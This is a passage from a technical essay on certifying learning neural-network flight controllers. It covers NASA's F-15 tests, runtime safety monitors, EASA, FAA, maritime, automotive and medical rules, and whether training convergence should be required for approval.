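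Burken and Larson report that the floating limiter disengaged the network 14 times. They don't say how many of these disengagements were responses to dangerous commands and how many were false alarms, or how many hours the network was on, so we can't tell from the count how often the network issued dangerous commands.

### Flying with learning on and off

Two test pilots rated the airplane's handling in formation flight and while tracking another airplane in a 3 g turn. They used the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent handling to 10 for loss of control. Ratings up to 3 count as Level 1, 4 to 6 as Level 2 and 7 to 9 as Level 3. The project's official goal was to improve handling by one level after a simulated failure.

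The table shows the ratings for precise position-keeping in formation flight. With no failure, both pilots gave ratings of 2 or better.

| Simulated failure | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canard gain −0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Stabilator locked at trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Locked 2 degrees from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
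| Locked 4 degrees from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Learning clearly helped with the canard failure in this task, but the results with the locked stabilator were mixed. Pilot A's rating in the second row improved from 5 to 3 (Level 2 to Level 1) with the network's learning off both times. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes attribute the improvement to practice, partly because the pilot had begun, without noticing, to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. Anyone comparing the first flight without learning to a later flight with it would have mistaken the pilot's improvement for an effect of the network.

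Pilot B's ratings of 7 came from a pilot-induced oscillation in roll that appeared only with learning on. To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes took the weights recorded at the end of the formation task, froze them in a simplified model of the airplane and changed them one at a time. One weight in the pitch network, which fed roll signals into pitch, made the roll response abnormal, but it also reduced the unwanted pitching that roll commands caused. A larger value of one weight in the roll network would have corrected the roll response with no apparent drawback.

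The roll network had not learned that value because the roll errors stayed inside its dead zone, even during the oscillation. The engineers had added the dead zone to stop the network from learning from small errors. It was much like the threshold in Jacklin's helicopter controller.

In a typical formation run, the pitch weights jumped after the failure, moved again when the pilot flew more aggressively, and were nearly constant about a minute into the run. One of them settled at its limit, which may have restricted how well the airplane could follow pitch commands. The roll weights hardly changed after the initial adjustment. A criterion requiring only that the weights be bounded and settle would probably have accepted the runs with the roll oscillation but would have rejected the harmless yaw drift in the simulator.

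The flights also showed how much the learning depended on the pilot. Pilot A noticed an improvement after about 30 seconds of formation flight, when the weights changed significantly, which is a long time if useful learning must happen within a few seconds. Because the network learned more from aggressive maneuvers, the team added training maneuvers, in which the pilot moved the stick sharply forward and back before the task. In 3 g tracking with the stabilator locked 4 degrees from trim, these improved pilot A's ratings from 4 to 3 for reaching the target and from 5 to 3 for staying on it, though the tendency to oscillate remained. The maneuvers supplied what control engineers call excitation, but the pilot of a newly damaged airliner probably would not want to perform them.

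### Monitors for the learning itself

Other researchers in the program proposed monitors that could show whether the learning was going well. Burken and Larson do not mention them in their overview of the safety monitors, and the tests described here all used simulators.

The *online stability monitor* consists of the four Lyapunov-like functions already described. Liu and colleagues intended it to complement Yerramalla's stability proof, and suggested saving computing time by switching it off in conditions known to be safe. It can detect a network that fails to settle, but not one that settles on inadequate corrections. Because its values also spike at every failure, it needs a time limit to distinguish a network that is still learning from one that is failing to learn.

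The *novelty detector* checks the data entering the network. It uses a method called support vector data description, which finds the smallest sphere, with center $a$ and radius $R$, that encloses the data from normal flight. A new data point $z$ counts as normal if

$$\|z-a\|^2\le R^2 .$$

A mathematical transformation of the data lets the boundary take shapes other than a sphere. Liu and colleagues fitted the boundary to 800 points from 40 seconds of simulated normal flight. The detector's output rose when a stabilator locked, and rose further when half an aileron was missing.

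A novelty detector can miss a failure that leaves the data looking normal, and it may raise an alarm in a healthy airplane during a maneuver missing from those 40 seconds. It is harder to decide what the system should do after an alarm. Liu and colleagues propose that, after a correct diagnosis, the detector could block unreliable data from reaching the network. But data from a damaged airplane are novel by definition, and the network exists to learn from them, so the detector needs a way to distinguish a damaged wing from a faulty sensor.

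NASA's confidence tool treats the second-generation network's weights as a probability distribution and calculates an interval around each command. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues tested it in the F-15 simulator. The interval was narrow in normal flight, widened sharply after a canard failure, and became much narrower again after the pilot moved the stick back and forth a few times.

The interval shows directly how learning is progressing, and engineers could use it to delay full reliance on the network until the interval is narrow. But the interval can also be narrow around a poor local solution. In other simulations, Gupta and colleagues found that the network reduced the initial pitch disturbance after the worst negative-gain failure but did not change the airplane's response to the pilot's next commands, a limitation that a narrowing interval would not have revealed.

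### What a runtime monitor guarantees

The F-15's first monitor failed because it waited until the airplane exceeded a limit, which left too little time to recover. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, describe a monitor that looks ahead instead. It needs a safety certificate, a function $B$ that is negative in every unsafe state and at least zero in every permitted starting state. If $B$ also meets a condition that keeps it from becoming negative as the system runs, the system stays safe.

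Checking that condition for every possible state soon takes too much computation as the number of state variables grows. With a grid of 10 points per dimension, a system with six state variables needs a million points. Henzinger and colleagues check only the states the system could reach in the near future. At each observation, one program calculates a region that must contain all of those states, and another verifies the certificate throughout the region. If the check fails, the monitor issues a warning and can trigger a fail-safe. A warning may be a false alarm, because the region also contains states the system will never reach.

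The guarantee requires the monitor to finish each check before the next observation. If observations are $\varepsilon$ seconds apart and the fail-safe needs $h$ seconds, each check must look $2\varepsilon+h$ seconds ahead. For an airplane with 80 checks a second and a one-second handover to the conventional controller, the monitor must predict 1.025 seconds ahead and finish each check within 0.0125 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated satellite rendezvous, where it added little computing time.

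The guarantee holds only if the predicted region contains every state the system can reach, the verifier is correct, and a safe action is available when the warning comes. The monitor doesn't depend on how the controller works or whether its learning has converged, so it would suit a network that changes in flight. But damage can invalidate the prediction, because the airplane may no longer move as the model predicts. A region wide enough to cover any possible damage would probably trigger warnings constantly.

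The F-15 team could safely disengage the network because the airplane's damage was simulated. Bomben and colleagues ruled out larger stabilator failures partly because a sudden return to "the baseline aircraft" would cause excessive transients, which suggests that disengagement removed the simulated failure along with the network. The conventional controller then took over the healthy airplane it was designed for. After real damage, the stabilator stays locked, and the conventional controller may be unable to fly the airplane, as Rushby had objected. The 14 disengagements therefore show that the limiter could hand over control of a healthy airplane. To rely on this arrangement after real damage, an assessor would also need evidence that the fallback controller can fly the damaged airplane at least well enough to reach a runway or a safe place to eject.

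## What certification rules ask for today

NASA could rely on its own safety reviews to fly the F-15 because it was a research airplane. An airliner with the same networks would need approval from a civil authority, usually the FAA or its European counterpart, EASA. Neither has binding rules specifically for neural networks in aircraft. Both apply their general safety rules, and EASA has published detailed guidance on the evidence it expects to ask for.

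### Which documents bind an applicant

European aviation regulations are binding. Below them are EASA's acceptable means of compliance, which are methods a company can follow knowing that the agency will accept the result. A company may propose a different method if it can show that this also satisfies the regulation. EASA's concept paper on machine learning ranks below both. In the foreword to Issue 02, published in March 2024, EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives that "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance."

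The concept paper can still affect what a particular applicant must do. If a product has a novel feature that existing rules do not cover, the authority can write a special condition that the applicant must meet to get a certificate. In its AI roadmap of May 2023, EASA reported that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. The FAA can also write special conditions.

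EASA's Issue 02 covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which can act automatically while a person oversees them.

### Four objectives on training and stability

The table gives four of the objectives for the learning process. LM-07-SL applies only to supervised learning.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Evidence EASA expects |
|---|---|---|
| LM-05 | "document the result of the model training" | Curves of the loss and the error measures during training, and performance on validation data |
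| LM-07-SL | "provide evidence of the reproducibility of the model training process" | Estimates of how much the results depend on the choice of training data |
| LM-11 | "provide an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms" | Effects of changing the training data, and possibly the starting weights or settings |
| LM-12 | "perform and document the verification of the stability of the trained model" | Test cases with disturbed inputs, such as sensor noise, covering all the conditions the network is designed for |

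None of the four mentions convergence or sets a time limit on training. Another objective, LM-02, requires the applicant to write down the training requirements in advance, including the loss function, how the starting weights are chosen, and acceptable levels for stability. EASA lets the applicant set these levels because they depend on what the network is for.

The loss curves required by LM-05 show an assessor whether the loss had leveled off, was still falling or was swinging up and down when training stopped. But EASA does not say which of these is acceptable. It describes developers repeating training until the network reaches its expected performance. A network must therefore perform well enough to pass, but its loss need not have leveled off.

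The list in LM-02 is open-ended, so an applicant could voluntarily add a convergence criterion. The assessor could then compare the curves with that criterion. LM-02 also requires the applicant to explain how the loss function relates to the performance measures. This requirement addresses the earlier problem of a classifier whose loss falls while its accuracy gets worse.

However, LM-05 does not explicitly ask for the curves of discarded runs. If nineteen runs diverged and the twentieth produced a good network, the applicant could satisfy the wording by submitting only the smooth curve from the twentieth. That curve would be accurate, but the assessor would not learn how unreliable the training procedure was.

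### How EASA treats reproducibility

LM-07-SL links reproducibility to bias and variance. Suppose developers train a network on three different samples of data, and the three trained versions predict pitch rates of 4, 5 and 6 degrees per second where the correct answer is 7. The average prediction is 5, so the bias is −2. The variance, which measures the spread around that average, is about 0.67. A high variance means the network depends strongly on which examples the developers happened to collect.

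EASA recommends a model complex enough to keep bias low but not so complex that variance becomes high. It suggests estimating both by resampling. In $k$-fold sampling, for example, developers divide the data into $k$ parts and train $k$ times, leaving out a different part each time. If they use the same random seed every time, this measures how much the result varies with the data but not how much it varies with the seed.

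The next objective, LM-08, requires the bias and variance of the chosen model to meet the applicant's requirements. EASA suggests measuring them as the mean and variance of the "in sample error", which it defines elsewhere as the error on the training data. Both measures are zero for a network that has memorized its training data, even though memorizing is typical of models with high variance. The guidance for LM-07-SL avoids this problem by using validation data, and applicants would do better to use validation data for LM-08 too.

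LM-11 goes further by covering the effect of deliberate disturbances. EASA names replaced data points, added noise and labeling errors as possible sources of instability, and says applicants "may also" consider random starting weights, the optimization method and the tuning of settings. The gap between seeds in Cowling's robot experiments showed that considering random starting weights should be more than optional.

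EASA uses "stability of the learning algorithms" to mean repeatability of training, so an applicant could satisfy LM-11 without showing that the weights stopped oscillating. This is reasonable for a frozen network. LM-11 also requires only an analysis, so a thorough report showing that training is highly sensitive to the random seed would arguably meet it, unless the applicant has set a limit under LM-02.

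### Verifying the finished network

For LM-12, the applicant chooses the size of the input disturbances, but EASA wants them to represent the conditions of use. If a sensor's noise can reach 2 degrees, a test with 0.1 degrees of noise would not be enough. The tests must include both ordinary conditions and edge cases. A separate objective, LM-13, covers adverse conditions, such as snow and fog for a camera, and inputs designed to mislead the network. EASA considers formal proof promising for this purpose but so far limited to small regions around particular inputs.

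Under objective IMP-09, the applicant has to verify stability again after converting the network into the software or hardware that will run on the aircraft. Conversion can change its behavior, for example if the aircraft computer stores the network's numbers with fewer digits. A classifier that scores one answer only 0.001 above another may then switch to the other.

None of these objectives shows that the airplane and the network will be stable together. Developers have to test the whole loop because it can be unstable even when the network is well trained, as in the earlier example. The existing airworthiness rules on stability and control still apply to the complete airplane.

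LM-04 asks for a guaranteed limit on how much worse the network will do in operation than in development. One formula that EASA gives is

$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $G$ is the gap between the two error rates, $n$ the number of training examples, $\delta$ the accepted probability that the bound fails, and $d$ the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern the model can fit. For $d=100{,}000$, a million examples and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 0.55. An error rate of 1% in training could then be as high as 56% in use, as far as the formula can tell. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too large for neural networks.

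A large separate test set gives a much better limit. With 10,000 independent test examples and the same $\delta$, a standard statistical bound puts the true error rate at most 0.012 above the measured one, whatever the size of the network. This bound applies to the finished network, so it holds whether or not training converged. It fails if the test data do not represent operating conditions, or if the developers used them to choose among several trained networks. EASA warns that going back to training after a poor test result may invalidate the test set.

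### The ban on online learning

Issue 02 excludes the F-15's approach. As part of LM-02, the applicant should confirm that the system has "no capability of online learning." EASA adds that applications with online learning "will not be accepted by EASA at this stage." An F-15-type network would therefore fail regardless of its convergence time, Lyapunov proof or floating limiter.

The steps after training also assume a frozen network. To prepare it for the aircraft computer, developers turn the weights into constants and can remove the gradients, so the installed software cannot continue training.

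The scope of the ban is less clear. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, define machine learning as "algorithms whose performance improves as they are exposed to data." Read literally, this could include the one-gain controller from the section on Lyapunov proofs, which raises its gain as it measures the deviation. Engineers would normally call that adaptive control, and if a company did so, EASA would have to decide whether the concept paper applied. The safety problems, such as drift and loss of delay margin, would be the same under either name.

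The EU's general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence Act, is less strict and allows high-risk systems to keep learning in service. It entered into force in August 2024. Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs return as inputs and influence later behavior. Article 43 lets a provider specify certain changes in advance, so that they do not count as substantial modifications requiring a new assessment. Most of the Act does not apply directly to certified aircraft. Article 108 instead requires aviation rules to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, which still permits EASA's tighter limit.

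### From the concept paper to regulation

EASA has begun to turn the concept paper into regulatory material through rulemaking task RMT.0742. According to the terms of reference, EASA is basing the work on Issue 02, so the four objectives in the table are part of the starting point, though their wording may change before the material is final.

The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, it covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. A second proposal will connect these specifications to the rules for particular fields of aviation. Public comments on the first closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported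 that EASA had not yet published its responses. The proposal is therefore not binding.

The proposal keeps the ban on online learning. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on the proposal, EASA says that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments." Developers train offline and introduce new versions through a controlled, documented process, and systems in service are monitored for declining performance. EASA also told Halldale that it would initially limit how safety-critical an AI system may be. EASA's account of the proposal includes performance, robustness and data quality, but no condition on how or when training must converge.

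The proposal therefore allows learning only before approval or between releases, so applicants cannot seek approval for a network that learns to fly a damaged airplane during the emergency.

Such a controller would be years from approval even without the ban. A network that moves the control surfaces by itself, but that the pilot can switch off, would be at least Level 2. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035.

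### The 2026 draft and reinforcement learning

On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3, at which a system may operate with nobody present or with a person supervising remotely. As draft guidance, it has even less formal standing than Issue 02.

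Adding reinforcement learning does not necessarily mean allowing learning in flight, because developers can train a policy in a simulator, freeze it, and install it like any other network. But it does make repeatability more important, since the results of reinforcement learning can depend heavily on the seed. EASA's LM-11 mentions random starting weights only as an option, which would be a weak safeguard for such policies.

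Level 3 also raises the question of who intervenes when the network behaves badly. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, EASA suggests that a remote person can step in after an alert, or an independent "operational oversight system" can replace a watchful human. The oversight system is similar in purpose to the F-15's floating limiter.

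The post also describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to collect data. A company could use them to record how often a network would have given a wrong command. But they would provide little evidence about how the network would respond to damage, because an airliner may fly for decades without losing an aileron.

### The FAA and the industry standard

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes *learned* AI, whose training ends before operation, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in operation. The fuel-gauge network is learned AI, and the F-15's networks were learning AI. A network that developers retrain between releases is also learned AI, because each release stays fixed in flight.

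The distinction between learned and learning AI matters for certification because the FAA can examine each version of a learned system before it enters service, but not the versions that a learning system creates in flight. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods. It sets no requirements for applicants and no convergence criterion.

Detailed methods may come from an industry standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. EUROCAE, a European association that writes standards for aviation electronics, and the engineering society SAE International formed a joint working group to write it. In Issue 02, EASA described the standard as unfinished and planned to use it to complete its own list of accepted methods. In 2025, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus's defense division still called the group's learning assurance process "proposed." They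 examined how to apply it to military products because existing military standards, like civil ones, do not cover the shift from written rules to learned behavior.

Once published, the standard would become an accepted route to approval only if the authorities recognized it, as they recognized DO-178C for ordinary flight software. EASA expects applicants to use that guidance for the code that runs a frozen network, and to add evidence on the learning process that produced the network.

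### Ships

Ships generally need approval from a classification society, a private organization that writes technical rules and inspects vessels against them. One such society, Bureau Veritas, publishes *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI692, 2025), a guidance note that contains recommendations rather than binding rules.

Bureau Veritas asks developers to describe and justify how they trained a model, and gives the training loss curve as an example of what to include. As in EASA's LM-05, the curve is recorded but doesn't have to meet a threshold. Developers also have to evaluate reproducibility, which Bureau Veritas defines as consistent results under the same conditions. They choose the measure, then state and justify an acceptable score. A developer could pass easily by retraining with the same data and seed, as the simulator experiment with the shared seed showed. EASA's LM-11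 is more demanding because it tests under changed conditions.

The note includes a worked example of a model that detects vessels in images. Its developers trained it for 50 passes through the data with early stopping, which ends training when performance on separate data stops improving. The loss on the training data is often still falling at that point, so a rule that required it to settle would conflict with a method in Bureau Veritas's own example.

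One acceptance criterion in the same example is ambiguous. Accuracy on data unlike the training data must be at least 0.80, and the reported scores average 0.82, with a low of 0.76. Bureau Veritas comments that values above 0.80 suggest acceptable adaptability, but does not state whether the limit applies to the average or to the lowest score. A safety assessor would have to settle that before approving the model.

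The note lists continuous learning as one of several learning approaches and does not exclude it from its scope. For reinforcement learning, Bureau Veritas asks developers to include circuit breakers, guard against the system earning a high score in unintended ways, and document how they will gradually widen the range of actions it may try. Bureau Veritas is considerably more open to learning in use than EASA.

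A ship often has more time than an airplane to recover from a fault. In another example in the Bureau Veritas note, operators must be able to override the system within one second, and the slowest response in the test was 0.95 seconds. A badly damaged airplane could be lost within one second. The note also excludes the integration of machine learning into larger systems, so it does not provide a test for the loop that the ship and the network form.

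### Cars

ISO/PAS 8800, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2024, covers safety and AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document that ISO can issue before a full international standard exists. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A document on the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, lists it among current international standards, which suggests that interest in it extends beyond cars.

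In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and do not need government approval of a design before sale. Those standards do not require evidence that a network's training converged, and they contain no general ban on learning while driving. The government can order a recall if a vehicle has a safety defect. In Europe, an authority approves each type of vehicle, and UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires the manufacturer to check whether an update affects that approval. A network that changed its own weights on the road would fit poorly into this process, because the manufacturer would have no finished version to assess before the change took effect.

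### Medical devices

American law on medical devices comes closest to allowing approval of future learning in advance. Since December 2022, Congress has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one, as long as it follows the plan.

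The FDA's final December 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI is not binding, although the law behind it is. The FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and the method for developing and testing them. The method should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the procedure for installing updates. The FDA does not specifically ask for proof of convergence, and a manufacturer would normally show instead that a retrained model meets its performance limits.

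Suppose a hospital device flags dangerous heart rhythms, and its plan allows retraining every three months as long as each new version detects at least 95% of known cases. The manufacturer can install a version that detects 97%, but if the new version detects only 93%, the old one stays in use, whether or not training converged.

The FDA's guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between sites, so software can keep learning after approval. But the plan depends on testing each change before patients rely on it. Developers have three months to do this for the heart monitor, but had only a fraction of a second for the F-15's networks. An aviation authority could adopt a similar plan for networks that developers retrain between releases. For a network that has to learn within seconds after the aircraft loses an aileron, the plan would have to limit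 what the network can do while it learns, since nobody could test each new set of weights before the network used it to move the controls.

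## Whether convergence should be a condition of acceptance

None of the rules in the previous section make convergence a condition of approval. The case for adding such a condition goes as follows:

1. While a network's training is unsettled, nobody can predict how the network will behave.
2. Nobody can verify behavior that they cannot predict.
3. An authority should not approve a system that nobody can verify.
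4. Developers should therefore show, before approval, that the training has settled.

The argument is strongest for a controller that learns in flight. For a frozen network, it already fails at the claim about unpredictability.

### The case against it for frozen networks

Developers can test the exact weights a frozen network will use, so stopping its training early does not make its behavior unpredictable. The network may be worse than it could have been, but that will show in its measured performance.

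A network from a settled run can also be unacceptable. The one-weight controller that settled at −0.18, for example, left its control loop unstable.

An unsettled loss also does not mean that training has failed, as Cohen and colleagues showed. Gan (2026) proves in *Product-Stability* that gradient descent can reach a local minimum even where the curvature exceeds the classical stability threshold. The proof covers a class of losses that includes binary cross-entropy, a common loss for two-category classifiers. It applies to functions of two numbers that depend only on their product, which are far simpler than a full network.

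The strongest objection to requiring convergence is early stopping, in which developers deliberately end training before the loss settles, as in the Bureau Veritas example. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a large network can fit even random labels, but only after many passes through the data. If some labels are wrong, the network tends to fit the correct ones first, so developers can stop at the right moment, before it fits most of the wrong ones.

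To find that moment, developers set aside validation data and measure the error on them after each pass. They stop when the error has not improved by more than a small amount for a chosen number of passes, called the patience. Suppose the error must fall by more than 0.002, the patience is five passes, and the error after pass 20 is 0.080. If the error stays at or above 0.078 through pass 25, training ends, even if the training loss is still falling by 3% per pass. Choosing these numbers can take some experimenting, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games. Developers therefore need a third set of data, not used for any of these choices, to test the final network.

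Early stopping helps little when the labels are correct and the categories don't overlap, as with pictures of cats and dogs. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls it crucial when the labels are noisy or the outcome is inherently uncertain, such as which patients will die. Noisy flight recordings probably resemble the second case.

Training for longer can also make a network easier to mislead. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) examines networks trained on images deliberately altered to cause errors. Their performance on altered test images does not improve steadily with more training. One network, stopped by its validation error, misclassified 46.9% of these images, while the best version saved at any point in training misclassified 46.7%. The stopping rule therefore came close to the best available choice without using the test data. A rule that required training to continue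 until the training loss settled could have led to a worse network.

Early stopping is itself a convergence test, as a supporter of the criterion can point out, applied to the validation error instead of the training loss. A record of the validation error is useful to an assessor, but it adds little to a good measurement of the finished network. For systems that stay fixed in operation, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend using independent data to show that the network "has converged to an acceptable solution". An assessor can check this without knowing how large the last few updates were.

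### What Alippi's study adds

Alippi's experiments with randomly altered weights, described earlier, bear on both sides. Their robustness index is the smallest movement in the network's outputs that nearly all the alterations stay within, so a low index is good. For the estimated share of alterations within a given movement to be accurate to 5 percentage points with 99% confidence, the experimenter needs

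$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/0.01)}{2\,(0.05)^2}\approx 1{,}060$$

random alterations at each point in training.

The index moved up and down irregularly during training. Using more alterations did not smooth it, and Alippi attributes the roughness to training itself, because each update moves the weights some distance. Networks of the same design produced different curves when they started from different weights. Late in training, the index tended to rise or fall steadily, so some networks became less tolerant of changes to their weights the longer they trained.

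Robustness was only weakly related to accuracy, so a flat loss curve and a good accuracy score are both poor evidence that the network will keep working if the aircraft computer stores its weights with fewer digits. This is a reason to look beyond the usual tests, but the remedy is to measure the robustness of the saved networks directly, as Alippi's selection method does.

The networks had one hidden layer and one output, and the two training sets had 25 and 200 examples. Alippi calls the results preliminary. They give a reason to test robustness at the chosen stopping point, but they don't provide an estimate of how much robustness would vary in a large modern network.

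### The case for evidence about training

A frozen network is predictable in principle, but testers can try only a small fraction of the situations it may encounter. Testing every combination of five values for each of ten flight parameters would take about 9.8 million runs. Jacklin notes that certifiers often want a failure rate below one in a billion for a single system without backup. Showing that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion independent trials without a failure.

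The assessor has to rely on the network behaving sensibly between the tested points, and its training may offer some evidence about whether it does. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes underspecified training procedures, which can produce many different networks that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. In examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics, such networks behaved very differently in use.

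Testing a single network on ordinary data cannot reveal this disagreement. Developers have to train several networks and compare them, as in the seed experiments described earlier. This is the best argument for asking about the training process, but it supports repeatability rather than convergence as a criterion. The disagreeing networks may all come from runs that converged perfectly, and the loss curve of one run does not show what another run would have produced.

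Even repeatability is a poor pass-or-fail test. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training several models to perform alike on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data. The more such models the method can find, the further the task is from having a unique solution. All but the simplest tasks and models are underspecified to some extent, so a criterion that allowed no disagreement between models would reject almost every network.

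Good results on unfamiliar data may be accidental, so they are not enough to justify accepting a network either. Adding rotated pictures to the training data may help a network recognize flowers but not traffic signs, because a rotated arrow means something different. Developers who add rotated pictures assume that direction does not matter, and they cannot learn from a test on flowers where that assumption fails.

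Convergence helps explain why training runs disagree, even though an authority has no good reason to set a limit on the validation error curves. Suppose ten networks, all stopped after the same number of updates, disagree in 8% of cases. If their validation errors were still falling quickly, more training might have brought them into agreement. If the errors had leveled off, the disagreement more likely comes from gaps in the data, in which case the developers need more data in those gaps or a safe default.

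### What the York criteria ask for

Two sets of guidance with links to the University of York judge a network mainly by what it does. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, start from the safety case, a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular use. They divide the claim that a network is acceptably safe into four goals:

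- The network has correctly learned the intended function, or a part of it whose hazards the developers can identify and control.
- Its observable behavior is predictable and repeatable, including while it learns.
- It tolerates faulty inputs. This goal is optional, depending on the application.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

Kurd and Kelly mention local minima and the choice of stopping point as training difficulties, but neither appears in their criteria. They prefer arguments about the product to arguments that developers followed a routine process. But they do not reject process evidence, since a good process, such as developing the network in a formal language, might reduce implementation faults.

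They also want the claim that a network has learned the right function to be supported by an analysis of how its structure and weights produce its outputs. Good test results are not enough, in their view, because testing treats the network as a black box. This analysis is very hard for ordinary networks, whose behavior is spread over many weights with no separate meaning, so the researchers are interested in networks built from modules that engineers can interpret.

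Kurd and Kelly use "repeatable" to mean that further learning must not spoil a response that was already correct. A controller that converges quickly in cruise but loses its correct responses in climb would therefore fail. The controller whose two weights drifted apart while their sum stayed the same would pass, at least until rounding errors affected its commands, because Kurd and Kelly judge a network by its inputs and outputs, whatever its weights. For a network that learns in use, this describes what an assessor cares about better than settled weights would. However, the criteria contain no numerical limits, and Kurd and Kelly leave the detailed supporting arguments to later work.

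*Sufficiency of the learning process*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, gives guidance for any industry on the stage in which developers produce a model. This stage includes choosing the type of model, training it, choosing the training settings, and reusing earlier models. The criteria for whether this work is sufficient apply to the resulting model, which should perform well, cope with unfamiliar inputs, be reusable in other systems, and produce material that helps people interpret its outputs. They do not include convergence. The stage also produces a report on where the model falls short, which developers use to improve the data.

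Ashmore and colleagues also mention two facts that would make a convergence criterion hard to apply. Companies often keep their training settings confidential, and an assessor can learn less from a loss curve without knowing the learning rate. Developers often start from a model that someone else trained for another purpose, so the loss curve they submit covers only the last stage of training. The network may have learned much of what it uses in an earlier stage that they cannot document.

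### When the network learns in flight

The argument for requiring convergence is much stronger for a controller that keeps learning in flight, because the weights it will use to fly a damaged airplane do not exist when the authority approves it. Limiting each weight to a fixed range still leaves infinitely many possible values, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out. Testers also have trouble determining the right output, since it depends on what the controller has learned so far.

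Developers cannot show before approval that this learning has converged, so they can only offer a proof or simulations as evidence that it will. The NASA group noted in 2005 that no general method guarantees a convergence time. NASA also warns in slides on adaptive control that incorrect learning is worse than no learning. Jacklin adds that most engineers do not easily understand Lyapunov proofs, so the officials who decide on approval may not give them much weight. An authority that insisted on a proven convergence time would at present reject most such controllers.

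The claim that nobody can verify unpredictable behavior is too strong. The F-15's engineers could verify the floating limiter even though they could not predict what the networks would learn. Whether such a limit is enough depends on what the airplane can do without the learning.

Suppose damage makes the deviation in the one-gain loop grow at rate $a$, a conventional controller supplies a gain of 2.4, and a limiter lets a network add or subtract at most 1. The total gain then stays between 1.4 and 3.4. If we ignore delays, the deviation shrinks whenever the gain is above $a$.

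| Growth rate $a$ after damage | Conventional controller alone | With the limited network | Evidence the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Stable | Stable whatever the network learns | The limiter works |
| 1.4 to 2.4 | Stable | Wrong learning can make it unstable | A monitor switches the network off in time |
| 2.4 to 3.4 | Unstable | Stable only if the network learns enough, soon enough | The learning meets a deadline |
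| Above 3.4 | Unstable | Unstable | None would be enough, so the design must change |

Convergence time is essential only in the third row. With $a=3$, the deviation without learning grows exponentially at a rate of 0.6 per second, so it takes 4.6 seconds to go from 1 degree to 16. The network must add a gain of at least 0.6 well before then, and switching it off would lose the airplane. In the first two rows, slow learning degrades performance but would not lose the airplane.

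Wilkinson and colleagues draw a similar distinction for real systems. If learning only refines an estimate, for example to save fuel, designers can set a safe range and switch to its midpoint when the estimate leaves the range. They still have to show that the sudden jump is harmless. If learning directly reshapes the controller after a major failure, there may be no usable range or fallback, and approval may then depend entirely on analysis completed before the system enters service.

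Developers can say which kinds of damage their conventional controller can survive, and claim credit for learning only when the damage is worse. But nobody knows which case applies until the damage occurs.

Rushby suggests one way to combine limits with proof. Engineers would prove that the conventional part keeps the airplane stable as long as the network's adaptation is small, and that the adaptation stays small as long as the conventional part works well. Each proof assumes the conclusion of the other, so the engineers also need to show that both conditions hold at the start and that neither can be the first to fail. Tiwari's first result, which bounds the error while the network's approximation is good, resembles the first proof. The second proof must cover learning after damage, so this approach only narrows the problem.

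Giving the pilot control over the system may also lower the standard of proof. Jacklin describes an autopilot with a wing-leveling button that can recover an airplane from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. The authorities certified this function as part of the autopilot, which counts as a tool for the pilot. Jacklin suggests that a learning controller that the pilot switches on might similarly qualify for a lower safety category. This precedent is weak for a damaged airplane because the autopilot does not learn, and a pilot who cannot fly without the learning controller depends on it completely, even after choosing to switch it on.

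### Scheduling fixed gains instead

Developers can avoid the question of convergence by using gain scheduling, in which the computer chooses among stored, fixed gains. At any one flight condition, a gain-scheduled controller is an ordinary controller, so engineers can test each set of gains with established methods. Wilkinson and colleagues left gain scheduling out of their study because the existing software guidelines already cover it.

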